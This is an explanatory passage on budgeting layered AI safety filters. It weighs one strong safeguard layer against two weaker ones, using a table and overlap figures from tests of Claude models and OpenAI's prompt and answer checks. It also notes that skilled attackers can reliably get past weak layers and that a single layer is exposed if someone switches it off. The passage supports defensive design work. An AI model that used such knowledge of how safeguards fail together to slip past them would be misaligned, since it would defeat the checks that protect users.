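Money spent on separate layers could instead go into one better layer. Suppose a company can give its whole budget to one team or split it between two, and a layer with half the budget misses 10% of harmful requests. The better choice depends on how much a layer improves when its budget doubles, and on what share of the harmful requests missed by one small layer also get past the other.

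| Effect of doubling a layer's budget | Single layer misses | One strong layer is better if the two small ones share more than |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts its misses by three-quarters | 2.5% | 25% of their misses |
| Cuts them by half | 5% | 50% |
| Cuts them by a tenth | 9% | 90% |

If the two small layers were independent, they would share 10% of their misses and together miss 1%, which beats the single layer in every row. Overlap in real safeguards can be much higher. In Yang's tests, Claude Haiku and Claude Opus each missed 49% of what the other missed. On OpenAI's cybersecurity cases, the earlier estimate implies that the prompt check missed about 96% of what the answer check missed. A company with layers like those might do better to spend the money on one of them. Yang's fixed rules, by contrast, missed only 15% of what Claude Haiku missed.

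False alarms strengthen the case for a single layer. If two layers each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests and either can block, together they may block nearly 2% of them. A single layer with a 2% false alarm rate could be stricter than either of the two. Skilled attackers also strengthen the case, since a weak layer they can reliably get past adds no protection against them. A small company may not have enough staff to maintain two good layers, let alone test how they fail together.

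One strong layer is therefore the better purchase when more money still improves it quickly and the available second layer would miss mostly the same requests. But relying on one layer leaves the company exposed if somebody turns it off by mistake. Suppose the strong layer misses 0.5% of harmful requests when it is on, and is off for 1% of the year. If requests arrive evenly, about 1.5% get through, most of them while the layer is off. A crude set of fixed rules that catches half of all harmful requests, but none of those the strong layer misses, would cut the total to about 1%, provided it has its own switch so that the same mistake doesn't turn off both.
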